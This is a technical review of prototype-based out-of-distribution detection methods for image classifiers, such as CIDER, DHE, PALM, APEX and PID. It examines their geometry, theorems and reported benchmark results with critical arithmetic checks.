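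They say that higher values are better, but this formula gives a negative number whenever OOD embeddings lie farther away, because larger angles have smaller cosines. Converting each average to an angle before subtracting makes the measure positive. For example, average cosines of 0.44 for OOD images and 0.93 for ID images differ by −0.49, but the corresponding angles are 64 and 21 degrees, which gives a separability of about 43 degrees.

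The table shows the values for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The separability is an average over five OOD sets.

| Training loss | Dispersion | Compactness | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 67.17° | 24.53° | 12.04° |
| SupCon | 75.50° | 22.08° | 29.86° |
| CIDER | 87.53° | 21.35° | 42.51° |

The three networks rank the same way on all three measures, which fits the argument. But dispersion rises more from SupCon to CIDER (12 degrees) than from CE to SupCon (8 degrees), while separability rises less (13 degrees compared with 18). Something other than the gaps between classes must also affect where the networks embed OOD images.

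The separability values also depend somewhat on the reference points. When Ming and colleagues replaced each CIDER prototype with a random image from its class, separability fell from 42.5 to 38.3 degrees.

### Where the OOD embeddings lie

We can use these angles to check the claim that OOD embeddings lie between the classes. A point midway between two CIDER prototypes is 87.53/2 ≈ 43.8 degrees from each. ID embeddings are about 21.4 degrees from their prototype, so OOD images at such midpoints would give a separability of about 22 degrees. The measured separability is almost twice as large, because the average OOD image is about 64 degrees from its nearest prototype.

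Only about half of the OOD images could lie midway between two classes, even if all the others pointed in random directions. The share would be smaller if the images between two classes were spread along the arc between the prototypes, since most points on it are closer to one prototype than the other. So most OOD images probably do not lie between just two classes the way a fox might lie between cats and dogs.

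They could lie between more than two. If every pair of prototypes has cosine $s$, a point equally far from $m$ of them, in the direction of their sum, has a cosine with each of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(m-1)\,s}{m}}.$$

The table gives the resulting angles, using the average cosine for each network.

| Position of the embedding | SupCon | CIDER |
|---|---|---|
| Between 2 classes | 38° | 44° |
| Between 3 classes | 45° | 53° |
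| Between 6 classes | 52° | 63° |
| Between all 10 classes | 55° | 68° |
| Measured average for OOD images | 52° | 64° |

In both networks, the average OOD image is about as far from its nearest prototype as a point between six classes. Such a point moves 11 degrees farther from the prototypes when the dispersion rises from SupCon's value to CIDER's. CIDER's slightly tighter classes add 0.7 degrees, which brings the total close to the measured increase of 12.7 degrees. Ming and colleagues' argument therefore works better for a point between many classes than for their example of a fox.

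The OOD sets behind this average differ widely. With CIDER, CIFAR-100 images are about 53 degrees from their nearest prototype, about as far as a point between three classes would be. SVHN house numbers are 73 degrees away, farther than any point between the classes could be if all the gaps were equal. The ten prototypes span at most ten of the 128 dimensions, so an embedding can also have a component outside that span. Widening the gaps between prototypes does not directly affect that component.

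### Training with and without the dispersion loss

Switching from SupCon to CIDER changes the whole loss, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of dispersion. Ming and colleagues therefore trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 with each of the two parts of CIDER's loss alone and with both together. The table shows AUROC, except in the last row, which shows classification accuracy.

| OOD set | Compactness loss only | Dispersion loss only | Both | Change from adding dispersion |
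|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 | 79.63% | 54.76% | 73.43% | −6.20 |
| LSUN | 85.75% | 69.81% | 96.33% | +10.58 |
| iSUN | 84.45% | 54.99% | 82.98% | −1.47 |
| Textures | 87.21% | 44.26% | 90.42% | +3.21 |
| SVHN | 91.33% | 46.48% | 95.16% | +3.83 |
| Average | 85.67% | 54.06% | 87.67% | +2.00 |
| Accuracy | 75.19% | 2.03% | 75.35% | +0.16 |

The dispersion loss does not work on its own, because it does not pull images toward their class prototype. Training with only the compactness loss is enough for classification and gives an average AUROC of 85.67%, close to the 86.14% of SupCon with the KNN score.

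Adding the dispersion loss raises the average AUROC by two points, but lowers it by 0.16 points when LSUN is excluded. The improvement on LSUN is too large to be chance, since CIDER's AUROC on this set varied by only 1.8 points over three training runs. The average varied by about one point, so a two-point gain from a single comparison is weak evidence of a general improvement.

The drop on Places365 is also hard to interpret. CIDER's AUROC on this set varied by 3.9 points between runs, so the 6.2-point drop could be partly noise. The figure of 79.63% for the compactness loss is also identical to CIDER's FPR95 on Places365 in the main results, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

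CIDER's largest advantage over SupCon on CIFAR-100 was in FPR95, but the ablation reports only AUROC, so we cannot tell how much of that advantage came from the dispersion loss.

### Wider angles without fewer errors

Ming and colleagues measured the angles on CIFAR-10, where CIDER's advantage in detection is much smaller. Separability and FPR95 values are both available for four of the OOD sets.

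| OOD set | Separability, SupCon | Separability, CIDER | FPR95, SSD+ | FPR95, KNN+ | FPR95, CIDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 37.70° | 51.65° | 2.47% | 2.70% | 2.89% |
| LSUN | 28.55° | 48.37° | 10.56% | 7.89% | 5.45% |
| iSUN | 25.70° | 41.54° | 28.44% | 24.56% | 20.21% |
| Textures | 33.45° | 39.60° | 9.27% | 10.11% | 12.33% |

Separability rises on all four sets, but the FPR95 falls on only two. On Textures, OOD images are 6 degrees more separable with CIDER, yet the detector accepts more of them. With Places365 included, CIDER's average FPR95 is only 0.7 points lower than KNN+'s, which is within the variation between training runs. Their average AUROCs are almost the same, at 97.22% and 97.26%.

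Ming and colleagues state that CIDER's results in this comparison use the Mahalanobis score, which would make SSD+ the fairer baseline. CIDER's average FPR95 is 1.6 points better than that of SSD+, but its AUROC is 0.12 points worse.

Separability compares averages, so it can rise without reducing errors. Suppose a detector accepts images within 40 degrees of a prototype. Moving an OOD image from 60 to 80 degrees raises the separability but changes no decision, since the detector already rejected the image. If another OOD image moves from 45 to 35 degrees, the detector wrongly accepts it, even though the average distance of the two images has increased. FPR95 depends on the OOD images closest to the prototypes and on the ID images farthest from them.

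Separability also describes the projected embeddings, while the detector may score the penultimate layer.

*Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li and Zhang, 2025) measured the same kinds of angles for more methods. Their method, HamOS, generates artificial outliers in the space between ID clusters and trains the network to tell them apart from ID embeddings. NPOS also trains on artificial outliers, which it creates by adding random noise to ID embeddings at the edge of the data. Li and Zhang fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs with each method.

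They measure separation as the angle between OOD embeddings and the nearest prototype, without subtracting the angle for ID embeddings. The table lists this separation minus the compactness, which makes the values roughly comparable with the separability above.

| Method | Dispersion | Compactness | OOD angle to nearest prototype | OOD angle minus compactness | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD+ | 53.70° | 15.93° | 20.62° | 4.7° | 18.49% |
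| PALM | 93.72° | 40.88° | 53.12° | 12.2° | 32.25% |
| CIDER | 95.51° | 34.66° | 59.04° | 24.4° | 16.28% |
| NPOS | 90.57° | 31.92° | 70.51° | 38.6° | 14.39% |
| HamOS | 86.49° | 34.68° | 78.70° | 44.0° | 10.48% |

CIDER has the widest dispersion, but NPOS and HamOS detect OOD images better. PALM has almost the same dispersion as CIDER but twice its FPR95. Li and Zhang conclude that dispersion and compactness are not straightforward measures of how well a network separates ID from OOD data.

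HamOS trains with CIDER's loss, a CE loss and the artificial outliers. Its dispersion is 9 degrees lower than CIDER's, but its OOD embeddings are 20 degrees farther from the nearest prototype, almost as far as random directions would be. Training can therefore move OOD images away from the classes without moving the classes apart.

The difference between OOD and ID angles follows the FPR95 more closely than dispersion does, but SSD+ is an exception. Its OOD images are on average less than 5 degrees farther from a prototype than its ID images, yet it has a much lower FPR95 than PALM. Such a small difference can be enough to detect OOD images if the ID embeddings vary little in their distance from the prototypes.

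### DHE and its theorem

Zou, Wan and colleagues, in *Provable Discriminative Hyperspherical Embedding for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, set out to prove that dispersion helps. Their method, DHE, places the prototypes as far apart as possible before training the network. The main theorem concerns detectors that use a distance-based score. It states that

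$$\text{FPR} \propto \frac{\hat r_n}{\hat r_o},$$

where FPR is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts, $\hat r_n$ is the average distance between an ID embedding and its class mean, and $\hat r_o$ is the average distance between class means. Tighter classes and wider gaps should therefore both reduce errors.

However, neither average involves the OOD embeddings. If every OOD embedding were exactly at a class mean, the detector would accept them all, however far apart the classes were. The theorem can hold only with an assumption that links the OOD embeddings to the gaps between classes.

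One set of assumptions that would give the result is as follows. The detector accepts an input if its distance to the nearest class mean is below $k\,\hat r_n$, for some constant $k$. The distance of an OOD input is $\hat r_o U$, where $U$ is a random number whose distribution stays the same when the classes move apart. Then

$$\text{FPR} = P(\hat r_o U \leq k\,\hat r_n) = P\!\left(U \leq \frac{k\,\hat r_n}{\hat r_o}\right).$$

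This probability is proportional to the ratio only if $U$ is equally likely to take any value between zero and the threshold. That is unlikely on a high-dimensional sphere, where very little of the surface lies close to any given point. The assumption that OOD distances grow in step with the gaps matters more, and it is essentially the claim the theorem is supposed to prove.

The threshold in the theorem also differs from the usual one. Zou and colleagues set it $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$ below the mean ID score, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $\alpha$ is the share of ID inputs that the detector may reject. For $\alpha = 0.05$, this is about 4.5 standard deviations. By Chebyshev's inequality, at least 95% of ID inputs pass this threshold for any score distribution. If the scores are bell-shaped, 95% already pass a threshold about 1.6 standard deviations below the mean,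 so the theorem's threshold is not the highest that meets the requirement, although Zou and colleagues describe it that way. The theorem therefore describes a much more lenient detector than the one FPR95 measures.

The CIFAR-10 angles allow a rough test. An angle $\theta$ between unit vectors corresponds to a distance of $2\sin(\theta/2)$, so the ratio is about 0.38 for CE, 0.31 for SupCon and 0.27 for CIDER. If FPR95 were proportional to the ratio, SupCon's average of 13.66% with the KNN score would imply 11.7% for CIDER and 16.8% for CE. CIDER's actual value of 12.95% is reasonably close. But Sun and colleagues measured 29.15% for a CE network with the same KNN score, so the ratio does not account for most of the difference between CE and SupCon. The theorem is better treated as a rule of thumb, and it has exceptions, since very tight classes can make detection worse.

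### Prototypes fixed before training

DHE starts with one prototype per class, the average of that class's embeddings, and moves the prototypes apart by gradient descent on the angular spread loss. For $C$ classes and temperature $t$, this loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{as}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\log\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\exp\!\left(\frac{\big[\boldsymbol\mu_i^\top\boldsymbol\mu_j+\frac{1}{C-1}\big]^2}{t}\right).$$

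The square measures how far the cosine of each pair is from $-1/(C-1)$, its value in the simplex arrangement. With ten classes and $t = 0.1$, the exponent is 0.12 for a pair at a right angle and 12.3 for a pair that coincides. The loss is zero for the simplex and positive for every other arrangement. Unlike CIDER's dispersion loss, it also penalises pairs that are farther apart than the simplex angle.

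After placing the prototypes, Zou and colleagues fix them and train the network with what they call the prototype-enhanced contrastive loss, which has the same formula as CIDER's compactness loss. DHE is therefore close to CIDER with fixed prototypes and no dispersion loss during training.

Zou and colleagues say that DHE guarantees maximal dispersion and CIDER does not. The two methods have the same target, since the simplex also minimizes CIDER's dispersion loss. Bai and colleagues proved a similar result for the separation loss in HYPO, provided that the number of classes is at most one more than the number of dimensions. CIDER, however, can move its prototypes only by changing the network, which must also fit the images, while DHE moves them freely.

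The guarantee for DHE's procedure is also incomplete. Zou and colleagues compare minimising the angular spread loss to finding the minimum of a quadratic function. Each squared term in the loss is quadratic in a cosine, but the cosine depends on two prototypes, so gradient descent could in principle stop at a worse arrangement. A loss of zero confirms that the prototypes form a simplex, so this is easy to check in practice.

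Optimisation is unnecessary when there are enough dimensions. Kasarla, Burghouts and colleagues (2022) had already given a direct construction in *Maximum Class Separation as Inductive Bias in One Matrix*. It starts with two classes at +1 and −1 on a line. To add a third, it shrinks these two points to ±0.866, shifts them to −0.5 along a new axis and places the new class at 1 on that axis. The three points are then 120 degrees apart. Repeating the step gives a simplex for any number of classes.

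Kasarla and colleagues used these vectors as a fixed last layer for ordinary classifiers. A ResNet-32's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 75.77% to 76.54%, and they also report better OOD detection. Making the layer trainable lowered accuracy, so keeping it fixed may itself help.

### DHE's results

Zou and colleagues trained DHE with CIDER's main settings, including its network, batch size and number of epochs. The following results are for CIFAR-100, averaged over five OOD sets.

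| Method | FPR95, KNN | AUROC, KNN | FPR95, Mahalanobis | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SupCon | 62.21% | 86.39% | 62.33% | 86.64% |
| CIDER | 48.89% | 87.39% | 49.37% | 87.98% |
| DHE | 43.52% | 87.82% | 44.61% | 89.01% |

With the KNN score, DHE's FPR95 is 5.4 points lower than CIDER's, but its AUROC is only 0.4 points higher. Ming and colleagues reported a lower FPR95 for CIDER, 46.89%, which would reduce DHE's lead to 3.4 points. Published values for the same method can differ considerably. For SupCon with the Mahalanobis score, the FPR95 is 62.33% here and 67.16% in the CIDER paper.

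Greater dispersion may not be the reason DHE outperforms CIDER. With 100 classes, the simplex angle is 90.6 degrees, and moving prototypes from 90 degrees to that angle increases the distance between them by only 0.5%. DHE's FPR95 is 11% lower than CIDER's in relative terms. For the theorem to explain this difference if both methods' classes are equally tight, CIDER's prototypes would have to be about 78 degrees apart on average. That is possible, but on CIFAR-10 CIDER reached 87.5 degrees in one study and 95.5 in another. DHE might instead benefit from fixed targets, or from having no pair of classes much closer together than the average.

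DHE's speed advantage over CIDER is clearer. An epoch took 50 seconds with DHE or SupCon and 131 with CIDER. Zou and colleagues attribute CIDER's longer time to its continual prototype updates.

### What average dispersion misses

The case for maximal dispersion in DHE rests on a second theorem. It states that the squared distances between all pairs of $C$ unit prototypes add up to at most $C^2$, and that they reach this bound if and only if the prototypes form a simplex. The bound is correct, but prototypes can also reach it without forming a simplex.

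For unit vectors, $\|\boldsymbol\mu_i-\boldsymbol\mu_j\|^2 = 2-2\,\boldsymbol\mu_i^\top\boldsymbol\mu_j$. There are $C(C-1)/2$ pairs, so

$$\sum_{i<j}\|\boldsymbol\mu_i-\boldsymbol\mu_j\|^2 = C(C-1) - 2\sum_{i<j}\boldsymbol\mu_i^\top\boldsymbol\mu_j.$$

The squared length of the sum of the prototypes, which also determines the simplex angle, equals $C$ plus twice the same sum of cosines. Substituting it gives

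$$\sum_{i<j}\|\boldsymbol\mu_i-\boldsymbol\mu_j\|^2 = C^2 - \Big\|\sum_i\boldsymbol\mu_i\Big\|^2.$$

The total therefore depends only on the sum of the prototypes, and any set that sums to zero reaches the bound. With two or three classes, only the simplex sums to zero, but with four or more, many other sets do too, as the table shows for four classes.

| Arrangement of four prototypes | Sum of squared distances | Dispersion | Closest pair |
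|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | 16 | 109.5° | 109.5° |
| Square on a circle | 16 | 109.5° | 90° |
| Two at each of two opposite points | 16 | 109.5° | 0° |

In the last arrangement, two pairs of classes coincide, yet the dispersion is as high as it can be. Ten classes in five coinciding pairs can likewise have a dispersion of 96.4 degrees, higher than the 87.5 degrees that Ming and colleagues measured for CIDER. Average dispersion therefore does not show whether two classes have collided, and such collisions do happen in trained networks.

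In *Beyond the Simplex*, Sharma and Mourya (2026) show that prototypes of equal length that sum to zero exist in any space of at least two dimensions, for example as the corners of a regular polygon. The mean squared distance between corners is the same as in a simplex, but neighbouring corners get closer as the number of classes grows. With 100 classes on a circle, neighbours are only 3.6 degrees apart. Sharma and Mourya also prove that equal-length prototypes that sum to zero are all equally far apart only if they form a simplex, which requires at least $C-1$ dimensions.

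In experiments on CIFAR and medical images, performance still depended strongly on the score. Despite good prototype geometry, a score that divides the distance to the nearest prototype by the average distance to the others usually did worse than nearest-neighbour scores and scores based on the logits.

The error in DHE's theorem does not affect its loss. The angular spread loss applies to each pair of prototypes separately, so it is zero only for a simplex. CIDER's dispersion loss also penalises coinciding prototypes heavily, because each such pair contributes $e^{10}$ at a temperature of 0.1. The problem is judging the result by the average angle. The smallest angle between any two prototypes would be more informative.

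*A Coding-Theoretic Analysis of Hyperspherical Prototypical Learning Geometry* (2024) applies this stricter criterion by measuring the largest cosine between any two prototypes. For 100 classes, prototypes built from error-correcting codes could all be at least 90 degrees apart in roughly 64 dimensions, while a simplex needs 99 dimensions. For 1,000 classes, prototypes found by optimisation were poorly separated, and the codes guaranteed wider gaps when there were fewer dimensions than classes. Prototypes computed in advance, as in DHE, are therefore not necessarily well separated when there are many classes.

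## Is one prototype per class enough?

CIDER and DHE give each class one prototype and pull all of the class's images toward it. A single prototype may fit badly if a class contains several distinct kinds of image. Suppose the embeddings of a class form two tight groups 60 degrees apart. The best single prototype lies halfway between them, 30 degrees from each. A detector that accepts both groups must accept everything within 30 degrees of this prototype, including an OOD image in the middle, where there are no training images. With one prototype per group, the detector could use a much smaller radius and reject that image.

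Lu and colleagues, who introduced PALM, looked for this problem in a CIDER network trained on CIFAR-100. They measured the cosine between each ID image's embedding and its nearest prototype, and for some images it was close to zero. A random direction in 128 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.2 with the nearest of 100 prototypes, so these images were farther from their nearest prototype than a random vector typically is. A detector that used only the distance to the prototypes would reject them.

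With PALM, many fewer ID images were far from their nearest prototype. Part of this difference is automatic, because PALM has six times as many prototypes, and adding prototypes can only bring the nearest one closer. The measurement also doesn't show that the distant images form separate groups within their classes. Some may simply be unusual or hard to recognise.

### How PALM represents a class

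PALM, published at ICLR 2024, gives each class $c$ a set of $K = 6$ prototypes $\mathbf{p}_1^c, \dots, \mathbf{p}_K^c$. It models the embeddings of the class as a mixture of vMF distributions, one around each prototype. If $a_k^c$ is the cosine between an image's embedding $\mathbf{z}$ and prototype $k$ of class $c$, the density is

$$p(\mathbf{z}\mid c) = Z_d(\kappa)\,\big(w_1^c\,e^{\kappa a_1^c} + \dots + w_K^c\,e^{\kappa a_K^c}\big).$$

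The assignment weight $w_k^c$ sets how strongly the image belongs to prototype $k$. As in CIDER, the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. For one image of class $y$, this is

$$-\log\frac{M_y}{M_1+\dots+M_C}, \qquad M_c = w_1^c\,e^{a_1^c/\tau} + \dots + w_K^c\,e^{a_K^c/\tau}.$$

An image needs to be close to only one of its class's prototypes. If two equally weighted prototypes have cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 with the image, the nearer one contributes 99.8% of the numerator at $\tau = 0.1$.

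The weights in the formula vary from image to image, unlike those in a standard mixture model. The denominator also needs weights for the prototypes of other classes, but Lu and colleagues define weights only within an image's own class. An implementation has to choose the missing weights, for example by making them equal.

A second loss compares the prototypes with one another. For each prototype, let $S$ be the sum of $\exp(\text{cosine}/0.5)$ over the other prototypes of its class, and $D$ the same sum over the prototypes of all other classes. The prototype contrastive loss is the average of

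$$-\log\frac{S}{S+D},$$

which falls when prototypes of the same class move together and those of different classes move apart. PALM adds the two losses with equal weight.

Neither loss pushes the prototypes of a class away from one another. If all six merged, PALM would effectively have one prototype per class. Only assigning different images to different prototypes works against such merging.

### Assigning images to prototypes

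If PALM assigned every image to its nearest prototype, one prototype could attract most of a class and leave the others unused. It therefore requires all prototypes of a class to receive equal shares of the images. Let $w_{i,k}$ be the weight of image $i$ on prototype $k$. For each class in a batch, PALM chooses the weights that maximise

$$\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,\mathbf{p}_k^\top\mathbf{z}_i \;-\; \epsilon\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\log w_{i,k},$$

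on the condition that every image has the same total weight and every prototype receives the same total weight. The first term favours nearby prototypes. The second spreads each image over several prototypes, and $\epsilon = 0.05$ keeps this spreading moderate. The solution has the form $w_{i,k} = u_k\,v_i\exp(\mathbf{p}_k^\top\mathbf{z}_i/\epsilon)$. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds the factors $u_k$ and $v_i$ by rescaling the weights of each prototype to the required total, then those of each image, and repeating.

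Suppose a class has two prototypes, A and B, and four images in the batch. The table shows each image's weights, scaled to sum to 1.

| Image | Cosine with A | Cosine with B | Weight on A before balancing | Weight on A after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Total | | | 3.17 | 2.00 |

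Before balancing, A receives more than three quarters of the total weight. Balancing lowers A's weight relative to B's by the same factor for every image, until each prototype has a total weight of 2. Image 4 is equally similar to both prototypes, but 88% of its weight now goes to B. PALM stops after three rounds of balancing, when A's total in this example would be 2.06.

PALM then keeps each image's five largest weights and sets the sixth to zero. Lu and colleagues found that detection improved as they kept more prototypes, up to five of the six, so only light pruning was useful.

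Finally, each prototype moves slightly toward the weighted sum of its images:

$$\mathbf{p}_k^c \leftarrow \text{normalise}\Big(\alpha\,\mathbf{p}_k^c + (1-\alpha)\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} w_{i,k}^c\,\mathbf{z}_i\Big), \qquad \alpha = 0.999.$$

With batches of 512 images, a prototype keeps about 90% of its earlier value after a full pass through CIFAR-100. Slow updates are useful because a batch contains only about ten views per class, fewer than two per prototype, so the equal shares in any one batch may have little to do with the real groups in the class.

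The slow updates also weaken the prototype contrastive loss. Like CIDER's dispersion loss, it can affect the network only through the prototype update, which here passes at most a thousandth of the gradient to the embeddings. Lu and colleagues nevertheless report that removing this loss raised the FPR95 from 28.02% to 33.77%. PALM's average FPR95 varied by 3.9 points between training runs, so some of this difference could be chance.

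### PALM's results

The table shows the FPR95 values that Lu and colleagues report for CIFAR-100, with average AUROC in the last row.

| OOD set | CIDER, KNN | PALM, KNN | PALM, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 12.55% | 6.90% | 3.29% |
| Places365 | 79.93% | 61.87% | 64.66% |
| LSUN | 30.24% | 14.60% | 9.86% |
| iSUN | 45.97% | 30.76% | 28.71% |
| Textures | 35.55% | 37.04% | 33.56% |
| Average | 40.85% | 30.23% | 28.02% |
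| Average AUROC | 89.34% | 92.09% | 93.82% |

When both methods use the same KNN score, PALM does better than CIDER on four of the five sets, including Places365, where CIDER had barely improved on SupCon. PALM's main result of 28.02% is somewhat favourable, since Lu and colleagues report an average of 31.34% over three runs, although their averages for the individual sets imply 29.1%. PALM still does much better than CIDER on either average.

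The Mahalanobis score uses at most one mean per class, yet it works slightly better than KNN, which can exploit several clusters. The penultimate features of a class therefore seem to form roughly one cluster, even after PALM training. The extra prototypes may help mainly by weakening the pull toward a single point during training.

Lu and colleagues changed only the number of prototypes per class on CIFAR-100 and found that detection was worst with one prototype and improved as the number rose. *Distributional Prototype Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) replaces the separate prototypes with a continuous distribution for each class, which amounts to infinitely many prototypes, and derives an exact formula for the resulting loss.

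The temperature matters at least as much as the number of prototypes. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.05 raised PALM's FPR95 to 49.70%, and increasing it to 0.2 raised FPR95 to 52.88%, both worse than CIDER's.

On CIFAR-10, PALM's average FPR95 was 14.96%, compared with 13.01% for CIDER, although PALM's AUROC was slightly higher. This suggests that variety within classes isn't the main problem. If it were, several prototypes should help more on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100, because CIFAR-10's classes are broader and have ten times as many images each. CIFAR-10 leaves less room for improvement, but this doesn't explain why PALM accepted 34.07% of iSUN images when CIDER accepted 20.21%. PALM also did worse on CIFAR-10 in Li and Zhang's fine-tuning experiments, where its FPR95 was about twice CIDER's.

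On ImageNet-100, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the last part of a pretrained ResNet-50 for ten epochs. PALM had an FPR95 of 33.17%, compared with 37.47% for CIDER and 32.35% for SSD+, and the highest AUROC of the three.

PALM's results on near-OOD sets for CIFAR-100 depend heavily on how the images were resized. It accepted 27.02% of images from ImageNet-R, here a set of resized ImageNet pictures, but 66.19% from ImageNet-F, which was made from ImageNet with a different resizing method. The detector probably responds partly to traces of the resizing. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, PALM's FPR95 was 87.25%, slightly worse than CIDER's 84.87%.

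An outside test also favours PALM over CIDER. In *Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, Kasarla, van Spengler and Mettes (2025) evaluated the publicly released CIFAR-100 models with the KNN score. PALM's FPR95 was 38.27% and CIDER's was 43.24%. On the harder near-OOD sets, PALM's AUROC was 78.96%, compared with 75.43% for CIDER and 78.45% for an ordinary classifier. Most of PALM's gain over CIDER on these sets therefore made up for CIDER's loss relative to the ordinary classifier.

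### Training without labels

Because PALM finds groups of similar images by itself, it can also train without class labels. This version has one set of prototypes for the whole dataset. It creates two views of each image and trains the embedding of each view to match the prototypes assigned to the other view. For an embedding $\mathbf{z}$ and the other view's weights $\tilde{w}_k$, the loss is

$$-\log\sum_{k}\frac{\tilde w_k\exp(\mathbf{p}_k^\top\mathbf{z}/\tau)}{\sum_{k'}\exp(\mathbf{p}_{k'}^\top\mathbf{z}/\tau)}.$$

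On CIFAR-100, label-free PALM had an average FPR95 of 43.37% and an AUROC of 88.07%. CSI, the best earlier method without labels, had 53.55% and 86.11%, and Lu and colleagues note that CSI needs four times as much computation. About two thirds of PALM's improvement over CSI in FPR95 comes from iSUN. Even so, label-free PALM had a lower FPR95 than SSD+ and KNN+, which use labels.

### When prototypes of different classes collide

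Peng and colleagues, who developed APEX, trained their own PALM model on CIFAR-100 and found prototypes of different classes in almost the same place. They give each prototype a separation score,

$$Q_S = 1 - \text{the cosine to the nearest prototype of another class},$$

and count a collision when it is below 0.01, which means the two prototypes are within about 8 degrees of each other. The average angle between classes would barely reveal such collisions. They report 55 colliding pairs but also say that 9.17% of the prototypes collide, which is 55 of the 600 prototypes rather than 55 pairs. The collisions mostly involved similar classes, such as leopards and tigers, roses and tulips, or buses and trains.

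Peng and colleagues blame collisions on the fixed number of prototypes per class, since some classes are more varied than others. PALM could also contribute by dividing each class's images equally among its prototypes, because even unnecessary prototypes are then assigned images, including some that resemble another class. However, a collision mainly makes two known classes hard to tell apart. A leopard image near a prototype shared with tigers is still correctly identified as ID, so collisions don't necessarily make OOD detection worse.

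### Choosing the number of prototypes in advance

APEX chooses a number for each class before training. It computes features for the class's images with DINOv2, a large pretrained image model, and fits Gaussian mixtures with different numbers of components $k$. It then picks the $k$ with the lowest Bayesian information criterion,

$$\text{BIC}(k) = N(k)\ln n_c - 2\ln\hat L_c(k),$$

where $N(k)$ is the number of parameters in the mixture, $n_c$ is the number of images and $\hat L_c(k)$ is the likelihood of their features. More components always fit better, so the first term penalises them. With the 500 images in a CIFAR-100 class, a component that adds 100 parameters raises the penalty by 621. It is worth adding only if the log-likelihood rises by more than about 311.

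APEX trains with essentially the same losses as PALM. To test how APEX chooses the number of prototypes for each class, Peng and colleagues trained networks with random numbers of prototypes, and others with APEX's numbers shuffled among the classes.

| Prototypes per class | FPR95 | Collisions | Lowest $Q_S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six for every class (PALM) | 33.41% | 55 | 0.000 |
| Random numbers | 32.74% | 25 | 0.005 |
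| APEX's numbers, shuffled | 30.81% | 18 | 0.008 |
| APEX's numbers | 30.10% | 0 | 0.013 |

The finding of no collisions depends on the cut-off, because the closest prototypes of different classes are still only about 9 degrees apart. Peng and colleagues conclude from the shuffled version that each class needs its own correct number of prototypes. But shuffling raised the FPR95 by only 0.7 points, less than the 1.3 points by which APEX's result varied between runs.

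APEX also adjusts the detector. Each prototype has a quality $Q_k$, the sum of $Q_S$ and its average cosine with its own images. The class confidence combines these values as

$$\mathrm{Conf}(c) = \tau_q\log\sum_{k}\exp(Q_k/\tau_q),$$

and the detector shrinks the Mahalanobis distance to classes with high confidence. This does not measure quality alone. Six prototypes of equal quality $Q$ give a confidence of $Q + \tau_q\log 6$, while a single one gives $Q$, so the detector is more lenient toward classes with more prototypes.

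The adjustment lowered the FPR95 from 30.10% to 29.32% and raised the AUROC from 92.60% to 92.91%, both within the variation between runs. Applied to CIDER, it lowered the FPR95 from 46.97% to 43.36%, but the underlying score also changed from KNN to Mahalanobis distance. Ming and colleagues had found that this change lowered CIDER's FPR95 by 2.5 points, so it could explain most of the improvement.

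APEX's lead over PALM is also doubtful because it relies on a reproduced PALM model that did worse than the original. Before the detector adjustment, APEX's FPR95 on each of the five OOD sets is within 0.12 points of the value Lu and colleagues published for PALM. These five values average 28.1%, but Peng and colleagues report 30.10%.

Using DINOv2 makes the comparison less equal. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained it without labels on 142 million images, selected from curated datasets and a pool of 1.2 billion web images. Methods such as PALM and CIDER learn only from the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-100. DINOv2 has probably also seen images similar to those in the OOD sets.

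APEX takes only one small number per class from DINOv2, so the advantage this gives it is probably limited. The shuffled version suggests that matching these numbers to the right classes adds less than one point, but the numbers still come from DINOv2. A fairer test would choose them using features learned from CIFAR-100 alone, or let the competing methods use DINOv2 too.

### Adding and removing prototypes during training

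*How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (2026) introduces PID, a method that needs no outside model. PID starts from PALM's approach and changes the number of prototypes during training.

Between epochs 200 and 250, PID adds prototypes. It computes the variance of the images assigned to each prototype, and if that variance is more than twice the average for the class, it splits the prototype in two along the direction in which its images vary most. If five prototypes have a variance of 0.1 and a sixth has 0.4, the average is 0.15, so the sixth splits. But if all six had a variance of 0.4, none would split, so the rule can miss a class that is varied throughout.

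Between epochs 250 and 300, PID removes prototypes with a low boundary score,

$$B = \frac{1-\text{cosine to the nearest prototype of another class}}{1-\text{cosine to the nearest prototype of the same class}}.$$

A prototype with cosines of 0.2 and 0.6 has a score of 0.8/0.4 = 2, which is below the threshold of 2.5, so PID removes it. If the second cosine were 0.8, the score would be 4 and PID would keep it. The rule therefore tends to keep near-duplicates and remove isolated prototypes, which may represent unusual images. After each change, PID waits five epochs so that the network can adjust.

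PID reached an FPR95 of 25.27% and an AUROC of 93.93% on CIFAR-100, compared with 33.41% and 92.47% for a reproduced PALM model. The improvement depends on one precise setting for adding prototypes.

| Variance threshold, as a multiple of the class average | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| 1.7 | 34.71% |
| 1.8 | 33.44% |
| 1.9 | 36.70% |
| 2.0 | 25.27% |
| 2.1 | 38.56% |
| 2.2 | 42.17% |

At every other threshold, PID did no better than PALM. Its FPR95 was 34.42% without death, 41.20% without birth, and 43.04% without either. The last version should closely resemble PALM, but the two differed by 10 points, so something else in the training probably differed too.

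PID's average near-OOD FPR95 was 63.59%, compared with 66.48% for PALM, but most of this gain comes from the resized ImageNet-R images. Without them, PID averages 78.4% and PALM 79.1%. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, PID's AUROC was 67.71%, well below MSP's 76.30%.
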